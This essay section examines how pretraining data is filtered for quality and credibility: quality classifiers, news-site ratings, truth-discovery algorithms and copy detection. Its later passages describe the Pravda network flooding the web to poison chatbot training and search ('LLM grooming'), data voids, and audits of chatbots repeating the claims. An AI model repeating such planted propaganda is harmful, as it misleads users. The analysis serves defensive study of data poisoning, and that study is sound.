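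It also depends on already having some sources to trust. The fact-checkers knew which newspapers were reputable, which sites were partisan and why the first search result might not be the best. One found the link between the institute and Berman on SourceWatch, a website about public relations and lobbying, and then checked it against the National Public Radio story that the entry cited.

The study had only ten people in each professional group, so a few individuals make a large difference to the results, and two of the historians read websites much as the fact-checkers did. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that a sample two or three times the size, or a different set of websites, might have given different results. They also didn't test a group that used a checklist, so their case against checklists is an inference from the fact that the features that misled people are the ones checklists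 draw attention to.

A larger trial shows that students can learn the technique. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who learned lateral reading in a civics course with 94 whose course left it out. Those who learned it were afterwards more likely to read laterally and reach the correct judgement. But the comparison group studied ordinary civics rather than the CRAAP test, so this trial doesn't compare the two methods directly either. One of the 25 questions on the CRAAP handout is whether the reader can verify the information elsewhere, but a reader can answer most of the others without leaving the page.

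In the bullying and minimum wage tasks, Wineburg and McGrew scored people on how well they understood who was behind a site. The results show that a page's appearance is a poor guide to its origin, and that a skilled person can often find the origin in a few minutes. Neither task measured whether the articles' claims were true, so the results don't show how much more often a front group's claims are false.

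A classifier that scores only the text of a page does the equivalent of vertical reading. Lateral reading would require information from outside the page, but a pipeline would need to gather it only once for each website. A crawl can include tens of millions of websites, so software would still have to do most of this work. Grouping websites by creator, as archivists do with records, would also help. Judging by their web addresses alone, minimumwage.com and the Employment Policies Institute look like two sources, but an archivist who knew their history would file both under Berman and Company.

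Checking who is behind a source is consistent with Asheim's view that a selector should judge the book and ignore the author. The facts he wanted librarians to ignore, such as what kind of husband the author is, have no bearing on what the book claims. A restaurant lobby's role in an article against higher wages clearly bears on the article's claims. Asheim was also writing about which books to hold, and a library can hold the institute's reports even if its readers doubt them.

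### Holding a document and endorsing it

The process of selecting pretraining text most resembles library selection, because developers have a limited token budget and choose the documents they expect to be useful. Its effect is closer to advising a reader what to believe. Training on a document makes its statements more probable in the model's answers, and users usually cannot see which documents influenced an answer. Asheim could leave the final judgement to a reader who had the book in hand, with the author's name on the cover. A developer who removes source information from the training text takes that judgement away from users and makes it harder for the model to learn to judge sources.

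People sometimes assume that a library endorses everything in its catalogue. Ball (2026), in *"AI slop" in Library Databases*, describes a student who had to find a credible source for a university course and chose an article because it was in the library catalogue. Ball judged the article to be plainly AI-generated. No librarian had selected it; it came with two large databases that the library subscribes to. The company behind one of them, Nexis Uni, maintains that the database has no AI content. A developer who adds a whole collection to a corpus because of its reputation risks making the same mistake as the student.

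If the source stays attached to the text, deciding what to keep can remain separate from deciding what to believe. A developer could keep the institute's reports, as an archivist would, and the model could learn to treat them as a lobby's case against higher wages.

### Authority depends on the question

Such a label would need to show what each source has authority on. The *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015), from the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), an American professional body, states that authority is "constructed and contextual". ACRL no longer treats it as a fixed property of a document. Authority is constructed because different communities recognise different kinds, such as expertise in a subject, public office or having taken part in an event, and contextual because the level a reader needs depends on what the information is for.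 The army's commander, a military historian and a resident who watched from a cellar all have some authority on the capture of the town. The resident may be the best source on how the soldiers behaved but the worst on how many people died elsewhere.

Baer (2018), in *It's all relative?*, welcomes the principle because it challenges the simple division of sources into credible and non-credible. Bloch likewise held that no witness was good in an absolute sense. But *Is Authority Always Constructed and Contextual?* questions how this kind of authority relates to truth. Astrologers recognise leading astrologers, and their recognition is no reason to believe a horoscope. ACRL does not claim that it is, since it also expects experts to check the validity of what authorities produce. Recognition shows only whom a community listens to, so a developer who wants a truthful model also needs evidence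 that those people are more often right about the subject.

### The best library of 1900

To see what authority can and cannot provide, suppose developers trained a model only on the contents of the finest research library of 1900. By the standards of the day, its authors had excellent credentials and its publishers were reputable. The corpus would contain no spam, industry websites or AI-generated text.

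The model would do well on many subjects, such as Euclid's proofs and the date of the Battle of Waterloo, but it would be badly wrong about the age of the Earth. In 1897 Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists alive, put it at 20 to 40 million years. Many geologists wanted more time, often around 100 million years. The accepted figure today is about 4.5 billion, so a model that sincerely repeated Kelvin's estimate would be honest but wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Filtering the training text could not have prevented this error, because no reliable measurement existed to select.

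The library's authority would also lend weight to the prejudices of its time. Eminent anthropologists of the period ranked human races, and a model that learned to trust them would learn that ranking. ACRL's advice to look for biases in how communities grant authority applies here, though in 1900 the people best placed to object often had no access to the universities or journals that granted authority.

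Currency seems to be the missing test, but it should depend on the topic, because a rule that dropped all old documents would remove Euclid along with Kelvin, and most of the first-hand evidence about the nineteenth century. The CRAAP handout asks whether the topic needs current information. The age of the Earth does, but an old book is the best source for what Victorians believed about it. A developer can serve both purposes by keeping the date with the text, so that the model can attribute the estimate to Kelvin in 1897, just as it could attribute the casualty figure to the army.

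Today's best library must contain errors too, and nobody can yet say which statements are wrong. A developer who kept only the most eminent authority on each subject would make such errors harder to notice. In 1900, that rule might have meant keeping Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and dropping the work of geologists who disagreed with him. The geologists were also wrong, but a model trained on both sides could at least have learned that the question was open.

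## What data filters mean by quality

Developers rank web pages by "quality", a word that seems to include reliability, but they rarely rank them by how reliable their authors are. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) describe quality filtering as a step "to ensure accuracy", but they graded pages with a prompt about usefulness for teaching schoolchildren, and the prompt doesn't mention accuracy.

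*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of current methods, divides filters into fixed rules and learned judgements. For a learned filter, developers usually define quality in one of two ways. They choose texts they consider good and train a classifier to find pages that resemble them, or they have a large language model grade sample pages and train a classifier to predict its grades.

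### Matching a set of reference texts

OpenAI used reference texts to filter web pages for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description:

1. For positive examples, they took 80 million words from each of three collections: Wikipedia, a set of books called Books3, and OpenWebText, which holds pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
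2. For negative examples, they took 240 million words from a Common Crawl snapshot.
3. They converted each document into counts of its words and short phrases.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each word or phrase a weight, so that the weighted total separated the positive examples from the negative ones.
5. They applied the formula to new documents, giving each a score between 0 and 1.

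The finished classifier correctly sorted 91.7% of a test set. Its score estimates how likely it is that a document came from the reference texts rather than the crawl. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of each, as

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of document x among the reference texts and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. A score of 0.8 means that such a document is four times as probable among the reference texts. The formula has no term for whether the document is true or who published it.

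Truth can still affect the score through the choice of reference texts, but OpenAI's choices included both fiction and news. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors in Books3 mainly wrote romance, mystery and children's books. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, though the *Daily Mail* was also in the top ten. Reddit users had upvoted links to these pages, which shows that they were popular but not that anyone had checked them.

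### Reliable and unreliable news get the same scores

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether the filter separated reliable news from unreliable news. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting in a published list, and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085, where researchers usually require a value below 0.05). With samples this large, a difference of about two percentage points between the shares of the two groups above any given score would have been significant. So at any threshold, the filter would have kept almost the same proportion of each group.

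The ratings apply to outlets rather than articles, and an unreliable outlet may still report football results correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the scores don't reflect an outlet's reputation for accuracy, but not how the filter treats individual true and false articles.

Topic, length and pronoun use also affected a text's score. The team collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and examined 10,000 of the opinion pieces. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

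Scores also varied with where the students lived. With other factors held constant, the average score rose by about one point for each 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, each 17-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees, or each doubling of local home values. These effects are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But they add up to a sizeable gap between wealthy, educated cities and poor rural areas, even though students in wealthy suburbs have no obvious advantage in accurately reporting the result of a basketball game.

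The filter's scores also matched human judgments of writing poorly. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, they correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about misleading advertisements scored much higher than the rest. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

### Better reference texts would not solve the problem

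These results concern a filter from 2020, and a developer could replace its reference texts with something more reliable, such as medical journals. This might disappoint, because the score depends on how much more common a kind of text is in the reference texts than in the crawl. Suppose plain-language summaries make up 6% of the journals' text and 3% of the crawl, while descriptions of statistical methods make up 1% of the journals' text and 0.1% of the crawl. The filter ranks the descriptions higher, even though the journals contain six times as much summary text, because descriptions are ten times as common in the journals as in the crawl and summaries are only twice as common.

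The filter therefore selects whatever distinguishes a medical journal from an average web page. The average page is more likely to be an advertisement or a privacy policy than a well-written but false medical article, so formal prose and technical vocabulary are enough to distinguish the journal. A misleading article in the style of a journal would have both. To detect it, a developer would have to train the classifier on reliable and unreliable medical articles instead, and even then the classifier could use only differences visible in the text.

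Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtered text doesn't necessarily resemble the reference texts. They trained small models of 350 million parameters on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus, using several sets of reference texts. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But for most reference sets, it improved the models' predictions of the reference texts only up to a point and then made them worse. With two of the sets, the model trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference texts worse than one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

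In another experiment, the researchers used the top-scoring 20% of the corpus as a new reference set so that reference texts would be plentiful. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1% on the science test. They then filtered the corpus again against this set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on those pages under the same conditions scored 53.8%. They argue that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, including the weaker pages in the reference set.

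They also tested whether the score measures general quality. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, models trained on cleaner text often predicted damaged text better than models trained on damaged text. If the filter's scores measured quality in the same sense, training on high-scoring pages should likewise help a model predict low-scoring ones. It did not consistently help, and they concluded that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

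### Asking a language model to grade pages

Developers can define quality more directly with written instructions that list the properties they want. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an educational corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Its developers had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading the whole web this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the rest. They kept pages that the classifier scored at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens.

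The classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines the share of the classifier's selected pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher with the share of all pages graded 3 or higher that the classifier selected. The score therefore measures agreement with Llama, and nobody checked the pages' claims. The filter did improve test results. A model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered corpus. On the full ARC set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

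The grading prompt awards up to five points for relevance to education, coherence, clear writing and suitability for schools. A page can earn the first point even if it contains advertising. None of the points depends on whether the page is true or who wrote it. A well-organised lesson teaching that cracking the knuckles causes arthritis could meet every criterion, though Llama might still give it a lower score.

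Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much a document's grade depends on its presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined, and about 6% of the documents went from failing the filter to passing it. A customer's review of a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to a pass. The rewritten review contained the same opinions, but it had a heading and called the customer "the user".

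The grades that the classifier learns from are part of the problem. When students applied the same prompt to 100 pages, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's. But the researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Different definitions of quality also produce very different corpora. The classifier for DCLM, another open corpus, was trained on AI-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the pages that this classifier and FineWeb-Edu's rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot. Only 368 websites were among the top 1,000 by page count in both selections. Naver found that an English educational filter discarded useful Korean pages, such as game guides, travel guides and consumer reviews. According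 to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), Naver trained its own Korean classifier and, citing Nait Saada and colleagues, set the thresholds to remove clearly poor pages instead of selecting the best.

### A prompt that mentions accuracy

Developers can also include accuracy in the grader's instructions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPERON* for a family of French and English models, also called Gaperon, built at the French research institute Inria. They prompted the grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to consider "factual accuracy, use of credible sources (if mentioned), and absence of misinformation", along with clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. The grader combined all six criteria into a single rating of low, medium or high for each of 500,000 pages.

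This is closer to a test of trustworthiness, but it lacks most of the information such a test needs. The prompt gave Llama an extract from the page, without the web address or any details about the publisher. Llama could recognise a claim that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as a wrong date for the Battle of Waterloo. It could not check a new claim, look up an author or find out whether a cited study existed. If Llama had learned a myth in training, it might also give a lower rating to a page that corrected it. Because there was only one rating, good grammar and a clear structure could make up for doubtful facts.

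The team lost more information when it trained a small classifier to predict Llama's ratings. The classifier's F1 score was 75%. Most of its errors were between neighbouring ratings, but it gave a high rating to 77 of the 1,462 pages that Llama had rated low. It also received at most 512 tokens of each document, roughly 400 words, so it could not use a reference list or a sponsor's name at the foot of a long article. A small model given only the opening of a page probably predicts Llama's rating mostly from style and subject, since it stores far fewer facts than Llama. Godey and colleagues did not test this, because they measured only how often the two models agreed overall.

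The finished models wrote well but did poorly on tests. The main 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68% on six English tests, compared with 78% for OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Another Llama model compared the models' continuations of unfinished texts on grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style. It preferred Gaperon's in French, and rated Gaperon above OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 on scientific abstracts. Neither comparison tested truthfulness.

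The weak test results don't show that the filter failed, because FineWeb-Edu supplied about four times as many of that model's training tokens as the English web pages the new filter selected. In a smaller and cleaner comparison, the team trained four models on 50 billion tokens each. The model trained on the new filter's top 10% of pages and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu did best.

Test scores may be a poor guide to whether a filter selects accurate pages. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from well-known tests, with their answers, among almost 100,000 web documents. The DCLM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from a set of school mathematics problems in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make any leaked test question about 20 times as common in the training text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also tended to rank the questions highly, while Gaperon's did not. So a filter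 can raise a model's scores partly by selecting pages that resemble exams or contain the actual test questions.

### A front group and a clumsy expert

All these filters judge a page by its own text, which often doesn't reveal who is behind it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 could not identify any of 60 websites from the text of articles published after its release. Half of those sites were newer than the model, so it could not have named them, but the other half were well known.

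Suppose a restaurant lobby's front group publishes a 1,600-word article arguing that higher minimum wages eliminate jobs for teenagers. The article is fluent and formal, but it cites only the studies that support the lobby's position. A labour economist replies on her personal blog with 400 hurried words in her second language. She begins "I checked the data" and correctly explains that the article's main study counted the same job losses twice.

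| Method | The front group's article | The economist's post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's filter | High, because it is long, formal and about politics | Low, because it is short and in the first person |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | Probably passes as a clear introduction to an economic idea | Probably fails as too disorganised for a school |
| Gaperon's filter | Probably high, unless Llama recognises a false claim | Probably medium, because of its grammar and structure |
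| A list of trust scores for websites | Low, if the raters know about the lobby | Zero, if nobody has rated her blog |

The effects that Gururangan and colleagues measured in student opinion pieces suggest that a text a quarter as long would score roughly 18 points lower, and that writing in the first person would lower the score by another 5. The economist could regain some of those points by asking a chatbot to rewrite her post in the style of an encyclopedia, but that wouldn't make her argument any more correct.

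The last method in the table does use information from outside the page. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that searches for documents when it gets a question, then looks up each document's website in a list of trust scores compiled from several ratings. One version keeps the three most relevant documents whose websites score at least 0.7 out of 1. Websites missing from the list get zero. This version could catch the front group, but it would also exclude an expert whose website isn't on the list.

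That system selects documents for answering a question rather than for pretraining, but pretraining researchers are also studying whole websites. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) cites both work on selecting pages by their position in the web's network of links and TrustRank, a method for fighting search spam. TrustRank starts with a small set of websites that people have checked and passes trust along their links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to spam. A link is evidence from outside the page, but it shows only that another site's owner chose to link there, not that the page is accurate.

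### Style as a rough guide to accuracy

Defenders of quality filters can reply that a filter only needs to be right on average. A publisher that pays for editing may also pay for fact-checking, while a spam site pays for neither. If well-written pages are usually more accurate, a filter that measures only style will still improve the corpus.

The reply is plausible, and an invented example shows how far it holds. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 pages are badly written, and 30% of those are misleading. Another 380 are well written and sincere, and 5% of those are misleading through honest error. The last 20 are well-written articles from front groups, all of them misleading. A filter that removes every badly written page reduces the misleading share of the corpus from 22% to 10%. But it also raises the front groups' share of the corpus from 2% to 5%, and their articles now make up about half of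 the misleading pages instead of about a tenth. The corpus is more accurate on average, but the misleading pages left in it are much more likely to be deliberately misleading.

The news experiment also suggests that style and accuracy may be only weakly correlated among pages of the same kind. Unreliable outlets wrote well enough to score the same as reliable ones. Style may help a filter separate news from spam, but not good reporting from bad.

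Any correlation is also likely to weaken. A polished style once required a competent writer and often an editor, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz produced it with only a short prompt to an openly available model. Anyone who wants to get a page into training corpora can do the same. Some early developers kept a few low-scoring pages to limit their classifiers' biases, as *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains. That would give the economist's post a chance of surviving, but it wouldn't stop the front group's article.

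Developers can measure how well style predicts accuracy for their own filters. They could repeat Gururangan and colleagues' experiment using individually fact-checked articles instead of rated outlets, and compare the filter's scores for true and false articles of similar length on the same subject. If the scores don't differ, the filter doesn't help them choose between two well-written accounts that disagree.

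## Measuring a source by its record and by corroboration

When two well-written accounts disagree, a developer can check how often each publisher has been right before and whether sources that didn't copy it report the same thing. Several organisations rate the records of news sites, and computer scientists have written algorithms that estimate a source's accuracy from its agreement with other sources. Both approaches work less well when many websites repeat a single source.

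### Ratings of news sites

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, gives each site a score from 0 to 100. It uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher is worse, and 7 or more means "low" or "very low".

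Different raters put sites in a broadly similar order. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 web domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can still differ sharply over a single site. On a common scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.75, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

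A developer also cannot apply one list's threshold to another. A cut-off of 0.6 would reject 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the two groups rated different sites. Lin, Lasser and colleagues combined the sets of ratings into a single score, which reduces the effect of any one rater's bias. They point out that averaging does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

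The main limitation is coverage. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* page lists more than 35,000 sources, which NewsGuard says account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine existing ratings for 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. The August 2026 crawl had 40.2 million hosts, so even the longer list covers fewer than one in a thousand. That list would cover a larger share of pages, because news sites are big, but most company pages, forums and personal blogs have no rating.

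Science Feedback fills part of the gap by scoring some sources on their status. It gives the top score to 892 university domains because the universities appear in a ranking of the world's leading universities. That ranking measures academic excellence, and nobody has checked whether the universities' web pages are accurate.

Disreputable sites often reprint reports from news agencies such as the Associated Press. If the developer removes duplicates and happens to keep the disreputable site's copy, a later filter on site ratings will remove the report from the pretraining data altogether.

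### Background checks in words

A written account of a source can give more information than a score. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check, removed the ratings and used the remaining text to test whether language models could write similar reports. A background check describes a source's owner, funding, aims, known biases and failed fact-checks. It can also warn that a source is unreliable on one subject, such as health care. Historians and fact-checkers look for much the same facts.

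The system ran seven fixed web searches for each source, extracted an answer from each result and had a language model add the answers to a draft. The best version, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, recovered only 26.1% of the facts in the human-written reports, compared with 22.7% without searching. The scoring was imperfect, since the human reports scored 84.1% when checked against themselves. The missing facts were most often names, such as the editor's. Newer models with better search tools would probably find more.

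Even these incomplete checks helped. Eleven researchers answered questions using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with background checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). They also compared pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from a single web page, one with a check on the page's source and one without. They preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one written without it in 26. These results measure readers' judgments, not how often the answers were true. GPT-4 was also given the check as it wrote, which is different from learning about a source in training.

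### Scoring sites by the facts they state

Google researchers tried to measure accuracy directly, for far more sites than people could rate. The method of Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, starts from the idea that accurate sources state true facts and that true facts tend to come from accurate sources. Since neither is known at the outset, the algorithm estimates both together:

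1. Sixteen programs extract facts from web pages in a fixed form of subject, attribute and value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Every source starts with the same assumed accuracy, 0.8.
3. For each subject and attribute, the algorithm calculates how probable each competing value is, giving more weight to sources with higher accuracy.
4. It resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that the source states.
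5. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The extraction programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. The researchers therefore also estimated whether each page contained the fact, so that a website would not lose trust because of a program's mistake.

The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than 2 billion pages on 26 million websites. It found at least five usable facts for 119 million pages and for 5.6 million websites, about 160 times as many sites as NewsGuard lists. To check the results, the researchers examined ten facts from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. None of the other 15 failed because its facts were false. Most stated mainly trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site were in Hindi.

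Accuracy and popularity were almost unrelated. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page based on the links to it from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A developer who selected sites by PageRank would therefore miss many accurate ones. The check on sites with high trust scores doesn't show how many reliable sites had low trust scores.

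The method's larger weakness is that it can only check facts with one settled value that a program can look up and compare. A restaurant lobby's front group could get every name, date and place right and earn an excellent score while misleading readers about wages. Langlois and Seignobos would have recognised this as a framework of truth around a false claim. The algorithm can score a site separately for each kind of fact, such as dates of birth, which fits Bloch's view that a witness is reliable only on some matters, but it can't check a claim like "higher minimum wages eliminate jobs" in this way.

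### When two weaker sources outweigh a better one

The algorithm needs a rule for weighing sources that disagree. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, derive the same rule as the Google team. Let A be a source's accuracy and n the number of possible false answers to a question. The source gives the true answer with probability A and any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Its answer is therefore nA/(1 − A) times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. For independent sources these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each source gets a vote of

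ln(nA/(1 − A))

Suppose one source with an accuracy of 0.9 gives one answer, and two independent sources, each with an accuracy of 0.6, agree on another. Which answer is more probable depends on how many wrong answers are possible.

| | Ten possible false answers | One possible false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of the source at 0.9 | ln 90 = 4.50 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Vote of each source at 0.6 | ln 15 = 2.71 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
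| Combined vote of the pair | 5.42 | 0.81 |
| More probable answer | The pair's (69%) | The single source's (80%) |

If a question has ten possible false answers, a source that is right 60% of the time gives any particular false one only 4% of the time. Two such sources will rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. On a yes-or-no question, each source gives the single wrong answer 40% of the time. Two of them will often agree by accident, so a better source that disagrees with them should prevail. Agreement on the exact day of a battle is stronger evidence than agreement on whether the battle was a victory.

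The calculation assumes that every false answer is equally likely, which is not true of common misconceptions. There are many wrong things to say about knuckle-cracking, but most people who are wrong about it say that it causes arthritis, so n is effectively close to 1. A developer who used the formula with a large n would treat the myth's popularity as much stronger evidence than it is. The formula is therefore least reliable for imitative falsehoods.

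### What a copy is worth

The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent, and a second example shows how much depends on that. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone reports it, so the odds are 1 to 4. Three sources that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions then report that it is true. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the sources are independent, the odds become

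1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

or a probability of 94%. If the second and third merely copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Their reports multiply the odds by 1, the final odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, and the probability is 50%.

Copying causes errors like this in practice. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested several algorithms on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the authors' names on the covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71 books. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79, discounting copies instead raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. An algorithm that also allowed for similar spellings was right for 89. The shops that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among them alone was right only 58% of the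 time.

Their algorithm detects copying by looking for shared mistakes, as an editor of manuscripts does. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and there are ten possible false answers. If the sources are independent, they agree on the true answer 64% of the time and on the same false answer only 0.4% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, those rates rise to 76.8% and 16.1%. Agreement on a true answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while agreement on a false one multiplies them by about 40. The algorithm then counts only the fraction of each source's vote that is probably its own.

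*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this test doesn't work well when sources copy from a good one, because there are few errors to share. On the rare occasions when the good source is wrong, its copiers will seem to confirm the error independently. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it compares sources in pairs. The bookshops made about 385,000 pairs, but the 5.6 million websites that the Google team scored would make nearly 16 trillion. In 2015 the team described copy detection for billions of web sources as an open problem and left it out of their method.

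### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Removing duplicates from a corpus doesn't solve the problem, because it misses reworded copies, such as the fifty newspaper versions of the army's announcement. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method, which the Latvian company Tilde used for a model of 34 European languages. The software divides each paragraph into overlapping runs of five words. It marks the paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of those runs have appeared before, and drops the document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates.

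The invented headlines "The mayor secretly sold the town hospital to a foreign company" and "Foreign firm buys municipal hospital in covert deal with mayor" make the same claim but don't share even two consecutive words. Deduplication that looks for matching text would keep both articles if they were worded this differently. It would also keep translations. Bergmanis and colleagues found one Estonian medical document three times in their Estonian text and twice in their collection of translations, along with versions in other languages.

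Paraphrases that remain after duplicates are removed by wording have the same effect in training as independent confirmation. This method usually keeps independent reports, which seldom use the same words, but it cannot distinguish them from paraphrases. To do that, a developer would have to group documents by what they claim and then work out which source made the claim first.

### The Pravda network

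The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 across about 150 seemingly independent sites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found no original content on the sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. If all 150 sites repeated one state agency's story, a historian would count them as a single witness. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

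Several organisations have tested whether chatbots repeat false claims from this network and from similar sources. Their results differ widely.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, on false claims from the Pravda network | About a third of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots and 13 questions, for 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
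| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, on claims from another Russian outlet, for 3,000 answers | About one in six supported the claims; 52% refuted them |
| GDI, October 2026 | Two models, on claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claims, though not always as true |

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) wrote *LLMs grooming or data voids?* as a reply to NewsGuard. They objected that the company had not published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. In their own test, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site responded to narrow questions about details reputable outlets had not covered, and only four used the site to support a false claim. They concluded that the main cause was "data voids", subjects on which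 a search finds few good sources, so a chatbot uses whatever exists.

Their study was small, and only three of its 13 questions concerned widely debunked claims, but later results fit the explanation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The think tank Demos got less reassuring results with claims from a single sanctioned outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, deliberately chose subjects that mainstream outlets had ignored.

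Manipulators can also exploit data voids. An article in Lawfare describes how AI systems can repeat a story once it has spread through enough fringe outlets to fill a void. A propagandist who invents an event also creates the void, because no reputable reporter will have covered something that didn't happen.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI states that it had not. Mistral Large, a French model, answered in one trial that it had. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, only reports from Russian state media citing the ministry. A historian would treat an army communiqué the same way. But Claude could trace the reports to a single source only because they still named the ministry.

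These audits are weaker evidence about pretraining. Alyukov and colleagues and GDI tested models that could search the web as they answered, so a false answer may have come from a search result instead of the training text. GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it, but how often the answers agreed with the false claims did not clearly change. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims, in which case a list of banned sites would do little in pretraining either.

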